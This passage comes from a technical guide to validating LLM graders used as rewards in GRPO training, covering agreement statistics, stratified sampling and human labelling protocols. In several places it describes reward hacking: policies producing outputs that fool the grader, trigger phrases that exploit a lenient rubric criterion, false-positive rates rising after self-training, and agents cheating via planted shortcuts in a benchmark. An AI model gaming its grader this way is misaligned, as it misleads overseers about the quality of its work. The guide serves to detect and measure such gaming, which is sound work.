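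Comparisons between kappas from different datasets are much less reliable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, agreement was about 85% and kappa was about 0.48. On RewardBench, the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. But chance agreement alone is unlikely to explain the MT-Bench gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common outcomes would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but the kappa probably includes them. A team that reports both measures should calculate them from the same outputs.

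The comparison with people can also favour the grader unfairly. Researchers often score a grader against the median of several human ratings, then compare the result with the agreement between individual people. The median is less noisy than any one rating, so the grader has an easier target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by holding out each rater in turn and scoring that person against the median of the others. On three sets of software judgements, the best grader from each original study scored below the held-out humans overall. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage over people at judging the content of disputed code summaries came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed, since a human rater put in the grader's place showed the same advantage.

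### Error rates and Youden's J

J does not change with the mix of good and bad answers if the two error rates stay the same. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order as J. In one of their real cases, people had marked 83 of 1,000 responses as safety violations. One judge missed 20 of them and the other missed 36, but the second raised fewer false alarms. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), while the first had higher J (0.61 to 0.49). When a grader is used for training, a missed violation is a false positive, so choosing by accuracy would have meant rewarding 43% of violations instead of 24%.

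Collot and colleagues wanted judges that can tell which of several models misbehaves more often. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best one for this purpose 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Youden's J, which ranks judges in the same order as balanced accuracy, also suits training because it scales the learning signal when errors are random. However, J gives equal weight to a point of false-positive rate and a point of false-negative rate, which is wrong when the policy can exploit the false positives.

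J also depends on whose outputs the grader is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J for the same judge on biology answers from two small models and found 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for Gemma 3. Gemma's answers were 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts scored them 11.5 points lower.

In the worked example, the team can use agreement as a one-line summary and kappa to compare the grader with a second labeller, but it should use J to estimate how strong the learning signal will be. It should also watch the false-positive rate for signs of danger, although in stratum A that rate is based on only 16 bad answers, so its confidence interval will be wide.

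### Graded scores

Many graders return a score, such as 1 to 5. Exact agreement counts a 4 in place of a 5 as the same error as a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa distinguishes them by giving each pair of scores a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that distance. A four-point error therefore counts 4 times as much as a one-point error under linear weights and 16 times as much under quadratic weights. The choice is fairly arbitrary, so the team should make it before seeing the labels.

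Weighted kappa is just as sensitive to prevalence. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, two sets of scores for the form of summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. But weighted kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the scores fell in one category.

Correlation is the usual alternative. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rho does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that the two sets put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. All three ignore a constant shift, so a grader that scores every output two points too high can still have a correlation of 1. That shift is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it matters if the team also uses a fixed pass mark. Pearson's r is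 also sensitive to outliers. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one extreme point to a small invented dataset and got an r of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall's tau.

Some studies use a different measure at each level. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, uses weighted kappa or a similar statistic for single rubric items, an intraclass correlation for the total score on each task, and Kendall's tau for the ranking of models. None of these measures shows whether the judge can rank several answers to the same task, which is what GRPO needs.

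### Ranking answers to the same prompt

A grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores across prompts even when its rankings of the answers to each prompt are useless. Suppose people score three answers to an easy question 8, 9 and 10, and three answers to a hard question 1, 2 and 3. The grader scores them 10, 9 and 8, then 3, 2 and 1. Over all six answers the correlation is 0.90, because both sets of scores are high for the easy question and low for the hard one. But the grader ranks the answers to each question exactly backwards, so GRPO would reinforce the worst answer to each.

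*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 when each prompt's mean was subtracted from both sets of scores, as GRPO does with rewards. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

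A smaller test in the same paper is closer to GRPO because all the answers to a prompt came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks. The test had only 24 prompts, and another language model supplied the reference scores. Landesberg did not train a policy, so the link to training is an inference from how GRPO works.

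Landesberg also shows that a poor choice of examples can inflate the figures. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the main dataset raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. A validation set should therefore contain the policy's ordinary rollouts, without added examples that are obviously bad.

For pass/fail graders, the closest equivalent is to check whether the advantages change sign when the grader changes. Xin (2026) did this in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, the source of the 0.53 correlation between errors on the same prompt. Xin recalculated the advantages for 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers under four versions of an answer checker. For any two versions, at most 0.83% of groups contained an answer whose advantage changed sign. A team could run the same check with human verdicts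 in place of those from one version of the checker.

Xin's results also show that accuracy may be a poor guide to differences at the group level. The strictest checker was right on 75.9% of 5,556 human-labelled answers and a looser one on 89.5%, yet their advantage signs differed in only 0.53% of groups. Xin deliberately included many disputed answers in the labelled sample and did not weight the accuracy figures to correct for this.

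Measuring any of this takes several labelled answers per prompt. The worked example has only one, which is enough to estimate agreement but not to assess rankings, so the team would need a supplementary set. For instance, 50 prompts with four labelled answers each would give 300 pairs to compare.

### Ties

When a grader gives the same score to answers that people rate differently, its scores don't train the policy to prefer the better one. The judge in Landesberg's main test used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 67% of pairs. On pairs where neither the judge nor the reference tied, the two agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting unresolved ties as half right lowered this to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

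GRPO can magnify the opposite error, giving different scores to answers that people consider equal. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the grader gives seven of them 7.0 and the eighth 7.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth answer the same advantage as a lone pass among seven failures, even if the extra 0.1 reflects only its length or tone.

Several versions of Kendall's tau miss this kind of error because they ignore pairs that people tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about six. The most common version, tau-b, rates the two metrics almost equally (0.78 and 0.77), and three other versions give the second metric a perfect score. Deutsch and colleagues propose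 a simpler measure:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + pairs that both tie) / all pairs

This gives 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second. The *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a competition for automatic evaluators, also counts a tie as correct only when both sides tie.

Pairwise accuracy also avoids a problem with tau-b, which is undefined when every score in a group is the same. Researchers usually drop such groups from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding one metric's scores into a few broad bands raised its average tau, because the difficult groups became all ties and dropped out of the average. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from all-tied groups, so the team should report how many there are.

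Finer scores reduce ties but are sometimes less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with judges that gave each rubric criterion either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. With the stronger of the two judges, ratings also led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they matched the reference labels less often than true/false verdicts did. Those labels came from three larger models, not from people.

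Asking the grader to compare two answers is another way to reduce ties. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

### Rubrics

Small error rates add up across the criteria of a rubric. If the grader agrees with people on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, the chance that it grades all eight criteria of an answer correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To grade 90% of eight-criterion answers entirely correctly, it would need 98.7% agreement per criterion. If the errors cluster in a few difficult answers, more answers will be graded entirely correctly.

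Not every grading error changes which answer ranks higher. Suppose all eight criteria have equal weight, and one answer truly meets one more criterion than another. With independent errors on 10% of criteria, the grader ranks the two correctly 62% of the time, ties them 26% of the time and reverses them 13% of the time. If the better answer meets two more criteria, the grader ranks them correctly 83% of the time. Agreement per criterion is therefore a poor guide by itself to how often the grader ranks answers correctly, because that also depends on how far apart the policy's answers usually are.

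Scoring errors on individual criteria can cancel in the total score when they go in opposite directions. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' written answers, found that human raters often disagreed on single criteria but that these disagreements could offset each other in the composite score. Errors that lean one way do not cancel. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria that experts marked as unmet, but were stricter than the experts overall. The judge in *BLUEX v2* tended to be lenient.

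The team should therefore calculate both error rates for each criterion as well as the agreement on totals. A policy can exploit a single lenient criterion, and the damage depends on that criterion's weight. If a criterion is worth 3 of the 6 points in a rubric, a phrase that reliably triggers it earns half the reward.

### What to report

A grader's raw pass rate is a biased estimate of how many outputs are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct it with an old formula from medical screening, which in the terms used here is

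true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − FPR) / J

In stratum D the grader passes 80% of outputs, and the correction gives (0.80 − 0.525)/0.458 = 60%, the share that people passed. The paper also derives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the error rates. The correction assumes that the error rates still hold for the outputs being graded, so applying D's rates to a later training run is unsafe.

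Fiedler's checklist for published evaluations includes the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a confidence interval. Sensitivity is one minus the false-negative rate and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, so stratum A has a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 62.5%. The checklist also includes which sources of randomness the intervals cover, whether the labels came from the model under evaluation and, when a judge serves several models, the difference in J between them. Fiedler treats these figures as warning signs and does not set a threshold for an acceptable judge.

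For a grader used in training, the four counts for each stratum are also worth publishing. They take up one line per stratum, and readers who prefer another measure can calculate it from them.

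## Building strata from the outputs the policy produces

A grader's error rates depend on whose outputs it judges, so the team has to decide where the outputs will come from and how to divide them into strata before labeling starts.

### Error rates change with the model that writes the outputs

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then graded answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. The survey figure mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, so Youden's J was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

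The reason seems to be that weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a grader can spot without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one error early and reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound.

False negatives depended more on the question. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the answer they were grading, and on hard problems their solution was often wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

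These comparisons are between different models, but a policy also becomes a stronger model as it trains, so its remaining mistakes may get harder to detect even if it never learns to exploit the grader.

Training against a grader can have the same effect much faster. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics with their own verdicts as the reward, in an answer format that left little room for reasoning. Zhou then ran a copy of each original grader on wrong answers written before and after training. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model, and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, which had the lowest rate before training and the highest after.

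Training does not always make outputs harder to grade. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared graders with people on 100 answers to factual questions produced before reinforcement learning and 100 produced after it. Agreement rose for most graders and reached 95% for the one used in training. The paper suggests this is because trained models give more definite answers. A larger share of correct answers could also raise agreement, even if graders accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones at the same rates as before.

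### Where to get the outputs

Most of the outputs should come from the starting policy, which is the model as it will enter training. The team draws prompts at random from the training set and samples answers with the settings that training will use, including the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. A low temperature, which benchmark runs often use, would produce the policy's most typical answers and leave out unusual ones, which GRPO will reinforce if the grader passes them.

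*$R^3$* (2026), a study of training robots to reason in words, took its outputs from roughly this source. The base model answered 100 prompts from the validation set for reinforcement learning, and three people scored the answers. The grader matched the majority of the three on 90 answers, while the individual annotators matched that majority on 94.7 on average. This check covers only the start of training, as do strata A, B and C in the worked example, because all 19,000 of their outputs come from the starting policy.

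If the team has trained a similar model before, it can also use outputs from that run's later checkpoints. They show how answers change over hundreds of steps, which a pilot run may be too short to reveal. But the earlier policy adapted to an earlier grader, so its outputs may contain tricks that no longer work and lack ones the new grader would reward.

Best-of-n selection imitates training without changing the model. The policy answers each prompt n times, and the team keeps the answer that the grader scores highest. On hard prompts this greatly increases the share of false positives. Suppose that 5% of the policy's answers to a question are good, and that the grader passes every good answer and 10% of the bad ones. Without selection, 9.5% of the answers are false positives. If the policy answers 16 times, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer passes. A passing answer picked at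 random has a 66% chance of being bad, so about 60% of the selected answers would be false positives.

Zhou found that best-of-n selection, without any training, reproduced the grader's inflated scores in code and competition mathematics. But selection can only choose from answers the starting policy produces, so a behavior that appears once in 100,000 answers will probably not appear in a few thousand samples. A long training run may still sample that behavior and make it common.

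Unlike selection, a pilot run updates the model. The outputs should come from the end of the pilot, when the policy has adapted most, and the pilot should use the same prompts and settings as the full run. If the team repairs the grader afterwards, it needs a new pilot to see how the policy adapts to the repaired grader. The team can use the old outputs only to check whether the repair fixed the faults already found.

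Outputs from different sources belong in different strata. *CogEvol* drew its 128 rated pages from a small model before reinforcement learning and from a large model, to cover both weak and strong work. That coverage is useful, but mixing the two sources can inflate a correlation computed over all the pages, as Landesberg's unhelpful answers did.

### Choosing what to stratify on

The team must be able to assign every output to exactly one stratum before labelling, using the prompt, the output or the grader's score. Survey statisticians usually choose variables that separate groups with different averages, because this makes the overall estimate more precise. Another reason to separate a group when validating a grader is that the policy may produce more of it during training. A feature found in 2% of outputs hardly affects the average before training, but outputs with that feature should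 have their own stratum if the grader tends to reward it.

| Variable | How to measure it before labelling | Why errors may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Tags on the prompts | Some tasks require more judgement |
| Difficulty | Share of several answers to the prompt that pass | Graders reject more good answers to hard questions |
| Length | Word count | A long answer has more places for a mistake to hide |
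| Format | Search for refusals, lists, code or another language | Graders can misread unfamiliar forms, and policies can change form easily |
| Verdict or confidence | The grader's own score | Uncertain verdicts are more often wrong |
| Known failure type | Search for the phrase or pattern | The policy may learn to produce it |

Agreement between judges can vary widely by task type. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave software agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut, and had two language models judge whether the agents cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs overall. They agreed on 97.6% of runs for one kind of task (kappa 0.94), but on 86.4% for another, where the data contained nothing to learn (kappa 0.52). These figures measure agreement between models, but a grader's agreement with people could vary in the same way.

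Difficulty is hard to measure without an answer key. The share of the policy's answers that the grader passes is a convenient measure, but if the grader wrongly passes nearly every answer to a question, that question will look easy. For short answers, the team can instead measure how often the policy gives the same answer when asked a question twice, although a policy can be consistently wrong.

If the grader returns a probability instead of only a pass or fail, its confidence can be used to define strata. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) sort outputs by the judge's confidence, divide them into bins of equal size, and estimate true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each bin. In their tests, this reduced the squared error in a model's estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with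 the largest gains when human labels were scarce. But a policy that learns to fool the grader may produce bad outputs that the grader passes with high confidence, so the stratum of confident passes needs plenty of labels too.

Combining all these variables would spread the labels too thinly. Four task types, three levels of difficulty, two lengths and two verdicts make 48 cells, so 800 labels would put about 16 in each. Even if the grader and the labellers agreed on all 16, the exact lower bound on agreement would be only 83%. *Beyond Reasoning* has the same weakness, since its 200 outputs are split into eight cells of 25 each. Perfect agreement in one of those cells would give a lower bound of 89%.

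With 48 cells, a good grader would also probably fail in at least one by chance. A team with 800 labels should probably have no more than four to six strata that count towards the gate. It can record the other variables for every labelled output and look for patterns afterwards. If the errors cluster in long answers about children's doses, for example, the team can make those a stratum in the next round, with fresh labels.

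### An audit of every prompt

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang measured errors separately for each prompt, then trained on those prompts to see whether the measurements held. The prompts were short Python problems from MBPP, a public benchmark with about three unit tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang used the original tests as the grader and the extra tests in place of human labels, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones counted as a false positive.

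Before training, the starting model wrote 16 programs for each problem. A problem's leakiness was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra tests. Zhang then trained the model in two arms that differed only in whether the reward used the original tests or the extra tests. Both arms used the same 250 problems, with five random seeds and 400 GRPO steps. Zhang repeated the experiment with three small models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, and registered the main hypotheses in advance.

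The audit predicted where false rewards would occur. For the Qwen model, the rank correlation was 0.80 between a problem's leakiness before training and the share of its rewarded programs that were false positives during training. Adjusting for problem difficulty changed this only to 0.79. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives on the 77 problems the audit had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

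Zhang checked all 2,821 of these false positives from the Qwen runs against written rules and confirmed that only 47.57% of the programs were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. An earlier version of the rules had put the figure at 68.84%. The confirmed share was 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama, although Zhang checked the Llama programs less thoroughly. Many of the grader's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the test, which makes a stricter automatic test a doubtful substitute for a human label.

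The false rewards did almost no harm on average. The arm with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training than the other arm. On 292 new problems it solved 0.20 points fewer, and the upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless result. The share of false positives did not grow during training. It did not grow in runs of 800 steps either, although the test on the Llama model could have missed a moderate rise. Untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong outputs.

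These errors were systematic, but the policy did not learn to exploit them, probably because the mistakes that earned a reward differed from one problem to the next, as with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys.

The study was limited to short problems and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. An average can also hide worse performance on some problems. On 47 new problems that were also leaky, the Qwen model trained with the original tests did 1.60 points worse than its counterpart, but the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

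Sixteen samples per problem were also too few for the hardest problems. For one of them, only one program had passed the original tests, so its measured leakiness of zero was based on that program alone. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 problems that the audit had recorded as clean. Even so, the audit took little effort and helped show which tests to repair first, since fixing those for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the false positives.

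The medical team can't copy this design because sixteen answers to each of 250 prompts would make 4,000 outputs, five times its labelling budget. A test suite can easily grade that many, but the medical team has to group its prompts and accept that it may miss a fault confined to a few of them.

### Dividing the labels among the strata

The usual way to divide a fixed number of labels is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states the rule, each stratum receives labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

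labels in stratum h = total labels × (W_h × S_h) / (sum of W × S over all strata)

Here W is the stratum's weight and S is the standard deviation of whatever the team is measuring. For agreement, each output counts as 1 or 0, so S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agreement rate. S is largest when p is 50%, so the rule assigns more labels to large strata and to strata where the grader agrees with the human labels about half the time.

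In stratum D, p is 0.78 and S is 0.41, nearly twice the value in stratum A. But D's weight is only 5%, so W × S is 0.021, compared with 0.109 for A. The four products add up to 0.260, so D receives 800 × 0.021/0.260, or about 64 labels.

The table compares this with other ways of dividing 800 labels. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The figures assume that each stratum is a sample from a much larger set of possible outputs.

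| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Standard error, pooled agreement | Standard error, agreement in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.05 points | 2.9 points |
| Proportional to weight | 400 | 240 | 120 | 40 | 0.94 points | 6.5 points |
| Neyman | 335 | 276 | 125 | 64 | 0.92 points | 5.2 points |
| Neyman with at least 150 each | 274 | 226 | 150 | 150 | 0.96 points | 3.4 points |

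Neyman allocation gives the most precise pooled estimate, but it is barely more precise than proportional allocation, and it leaves the estimate for D almost twice as uncertain as equal allocation does. The team's gate applies to every stratum, so each one needs enough labels to support its own bound. Neyman allocation would be reasonable if the gate applied only to pooled agreement. The last row is a good compromise if the team also wants to report a pooled figure.

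Published comparisons also find modest gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used five strata to estimate a model's score on a benchmark. Relative to simple random sampling, the average squared error was 90.9% as large under equal allocation, 91.4% under proportional allocation and about 84% under an approximation to Neyman's rule. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sampling two strata at different rates reduced the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%. The reduction was that large only when the model's ratings predicted human ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other.

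Neyman's rule also requires the standard deviations before the labels exist. The team could guess them from the grader's confidence, but Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that this can increase the overall error. When the grader's confidence was high for a group of outputs on which human verdicts varied, the rule assigned too few labels to that group.

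Liu and colleagues also tried collecting some of the labels in a first round and using the results to allocate the rest. A moderated version of this method had lower error than allocation from the scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. In tests on human preferences between answers, the method helped in one of eight settings. By default, Liu and colleagues use proportional sampling within strata defined by the automatic score. A team that needs a trustworthy bound should fix its allocation before seeing any labels, or exclude the first round from the final calculation.

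A stratum may meet the minimum number of labels and still leave the false-positive rate uncertain. In stratum A, only 16 of the 200 labeled answers were bad. The team would need about 1,000 labels there to find 80 bad answers, the number it found in D. For this rate, it is better to set a minimum number of bad outputs, then use a rough guess at how common they are to estimate how many labels are needed.

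### Sampling by the grader's verdict

The grader has already scored every output, so the team can choose how many passes and how many fails to label. This is useful when one verdict is rare. The grader passes only 32% of the answers in stratum C, and a random sample of 200 contains 64 passes, 10 of which are false positives. If the team labelled 100 passes and 100 fails instead, it would expect about 16 false positives.

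The same split would be a mistake in stratum A, where the grader passes 93% of answers and about 3% of those passes are wrong. A hundred passes would contain about three false positives, compared with six in the random sample.

Sampling by verdict distorts the error rates unless the team weights the results. Suppose people label 100 passes and find 10 wrong, then label 100 fails and find 5 wrong. The sample contains 105 bad outputs, 10 wrongly passed and 95 correctly failed, so the unweighted false-positive rate is 10/105, or 9.5%.

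If the grader passes 80% of all outputs, that figure is far too low. Passes make up half of the sample but four fifths of the outputs, so each labelled pass should count for more:

- bad outputs that pass: 0.80 × 10% = 8% of all outputs
- bad outputs that fail: 0.20 × 95% = 19% of all outputs
- false-positive rate: 8/(8 + 19) = 29.6%

The weighted estimate of the false-positive rate is three times the unweighted one. Weighting also lowers the false-negative rate from 5.3% to 1.4% and J from 0.85 to 0.69. Agreement barely changes, from 92.5% to 91%, so a team that looked only at agreement would not notice that the weights were missing. The share of rewarded outputs that are bad, 10%, is also useful and needs no weighting.

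Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, checked a grader on a balanced sample of this kind. For each combination of five datasets and two models, two people labelled 20 answers the grader had marked correct and 20 it had marked incorrect, without seeing the grades. The grader agreed with one annotator on 98.8% of the 400 answers and with the other on 96.2%.

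Those agreement rates would probably change little after reweighting, but error rates from the same sample might change a lot. The first agreement rate corresponds to about five disagreements. If all five were false positives, the unweighted false-positive rate would be 2.4%. Reweighting to a dataset where the grader marked 90% of answers correct would raise that rate to 18%, while agreement would still be 97.8%.

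Weighting works only if the team knows how likely each output was to enter the sample. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human labels, deliberately concentrating on difficult runs, especially those on which their two judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 usable cases, or 76%. They call the exercise a disagreement audit. A hand-picked set of hard cases is useful for finding out how a grader goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate the grader's accuracy over all runs.

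The team can use disagreement between two graders to define strata. Suppose a second grader disagrees with the first on 6% of outputs. The team could label 100 outputs chosen at random from that 6% and 100 from the other 94%, then weight the results by 0.06 and 0.94. The second group is essential because errors that both graders make can show up only there.

The grader's verdicts on unlabelled outputs can also make an estimate more precise. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the grader's average over all the outputs in a stratum and corrects it by the average error in the labelled ones. In stratum D, the grader wrongly passes 42 of the 200 labelled outputs and wrongly fails 2, so the correction lowers the estimate by 20 points to 60%, the same result as the formula from medical screening. The full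 method gives the grader's verdicts less weight in strata where they predict human verdicts poorly.

On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined this way gave about as narrow an interval as 600 ratings alone. But much of the gain may come from the strata. After Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten bins by score, the best correction of this type reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. The method also estimates how many outputs are good, which is not what the gate tests, so it is better suited to tracking the policy's quality than to deciding whether the grader is fit to train on.

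### When the mix of outputs changes

Every pooled figure depends on the weights, which reflect the outputs available before training. D's 5% weight is the share of pilot outputs in the team's collection. If the policy moves toward outputs like the pilot's, that share will grow.

Suppose D grows to 60% of outputs while A, B and C shrink in proportion, to 21.1%, 12.6% and 6.3%. The grader is the same and its agreement within each stratum has not changed. Pooled agreement is now

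0.211 × 95% + 0.126 × 90% + 0.063 × 92% + 0.60 × 78% = 84.0%

It was 92.2% before. The pooled false-positive rate rises from 20% to about 42% because most of the bad outputs now come from the stratum where the grader passes more than half of them.

The team can do this calculation before training for any mix it thinks plausible. Each 10-point increase in D's share lowers pooled agreement by about 1.5 points, so pooled agreement drops below 90% once D makes up a fifth of the outputs. A separate requirement for D avoids having to guess that share, since D's 78% agreement doesn't depend on it. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that error rates within each stratum stay fixed. In Zhou's self-training experiment, the false-positive rate rose while the number of wrong answers barely changed.

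## Collecting the human labels

The worked example counts every human verdict as correct. In practice, people misread answers, interpret the criteria differently and get tired, which affects the grader's measured error rates. A careful protocol reduces these effects and lets the team estimate what remains.

### Criteria, raters and blinding

Labelling starts with written criteria that state what an answer must contain to pass, which faults make it fail and how to treat common borderline cases. If the grader is a prompted model, its instructions should contain the same criteria. Otherwise some disagreements will come from differences between the two sets of instructions rather than from the grader's judgement.

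The first draft of a labelling guideline is rarely clear enough. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advisers, two annotators labelled a pilot set separately, and the researchers revised the guideline where the two disagreed. They repeated this until agreement was stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) discards the labels from its practice round, which is sensible because the raters have discussed those items with one another.

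Raters should see the prompt, the answer and the criteria, but not the grader's verdict or the stratum. The team should also shuffle answers from all the strata together. A rater who knows that an answer came from the pilot run may look harder for tricks. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) also hid which model had written each text and asked raters how confident they were.

The best evidence for hiding the grader's verdict is a preregistered experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of the people labels suggested by a language model. People accepted the suggestions so often that the mix of labels changed significantly. The model also scored significantly higher when it was evaluated against these labels. The suggestions did not save time. On the main dataset,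 people took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the difference. The task was subjective, so the effect may be smaller for answers that people can check against a fact.

Some researchers show raters the grader's verdict because it makes the work easier. In *RobustMAD* (2026), five experts saw the grader's score and explanation for 370 answers and marked whether they agreed. The paper acknowledges that blind scoring would reduce bias, but considers five separate scores per answer too tiring. An agreement rate collected this way is probably too high. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own verdicts. Seeing it helped them find details they had missed, but recording verdicts first does not remove the bias by itself. If the team rechecks only the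 outputs where people and the grader disagree, each correction raises agreement, and the mistakes that both made stay in the data. Any second review should therefore also include outputs where they agreed.

### Second raters, undecided cases and cost

At least two people should label a random subset of each stratum, and preferably every output. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. On the hardest distinction, a four-way label, the grader's kappa with people was 0.52 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. However, where both experts chose the same label, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time, so disagreement between the experts does not explain all of the grader's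 errors. The match rate rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two.

When two raters disagree, a third person decides the label, again without seeing the grader's verdict. The team should keep the original labels, because agreement measured after a discussion no longer reflects how often people err on their own.

Raters also need a "cannot tell" option, since without it they will guess. The annotators for *RouterWorld* (2026) skipped entries they could not judge confidently, such as long programs that someone would have to run. Skipping keeps guesses out of the data, but it may remove the outputs that are hardest for the grader. Suppose raters cannot decide on 10 of the 200 answers in stratum B, and the grader agrees with them on 171 of the other 190. Agreement is 90% without the ten and 85.5% if all ten count as disagreements. The team should send the undecided answers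 to a specialist and report how many remain undecided.

If two raters spend five minutes each on 800 outputs, labelling takes 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours. Adjudicating one output in ten adds about 7 hours. Having the second rater label only 50 outputs per stratum would reduce the total to 83 hours before adjudication, but three quarters of the outputs would then have only one label. The five-minute figure is a guess, so the team should time the practice round. It should also keep recording times afterwards, because a rater who judges a long answer in 20 seconds probably did not read all of it.

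### Keeping a held-out set

The team cannot validate the grader on labels it used to improve the grader's prompt. Each time the team keeps a change because agreement went up, part of the gain may come from chance features of those outputs. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts, each truly right 90% of the time, and tests each on 200 labels. If the results were independent, the best prompt would score about 94% on average. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to overstate the grader's accuracy.

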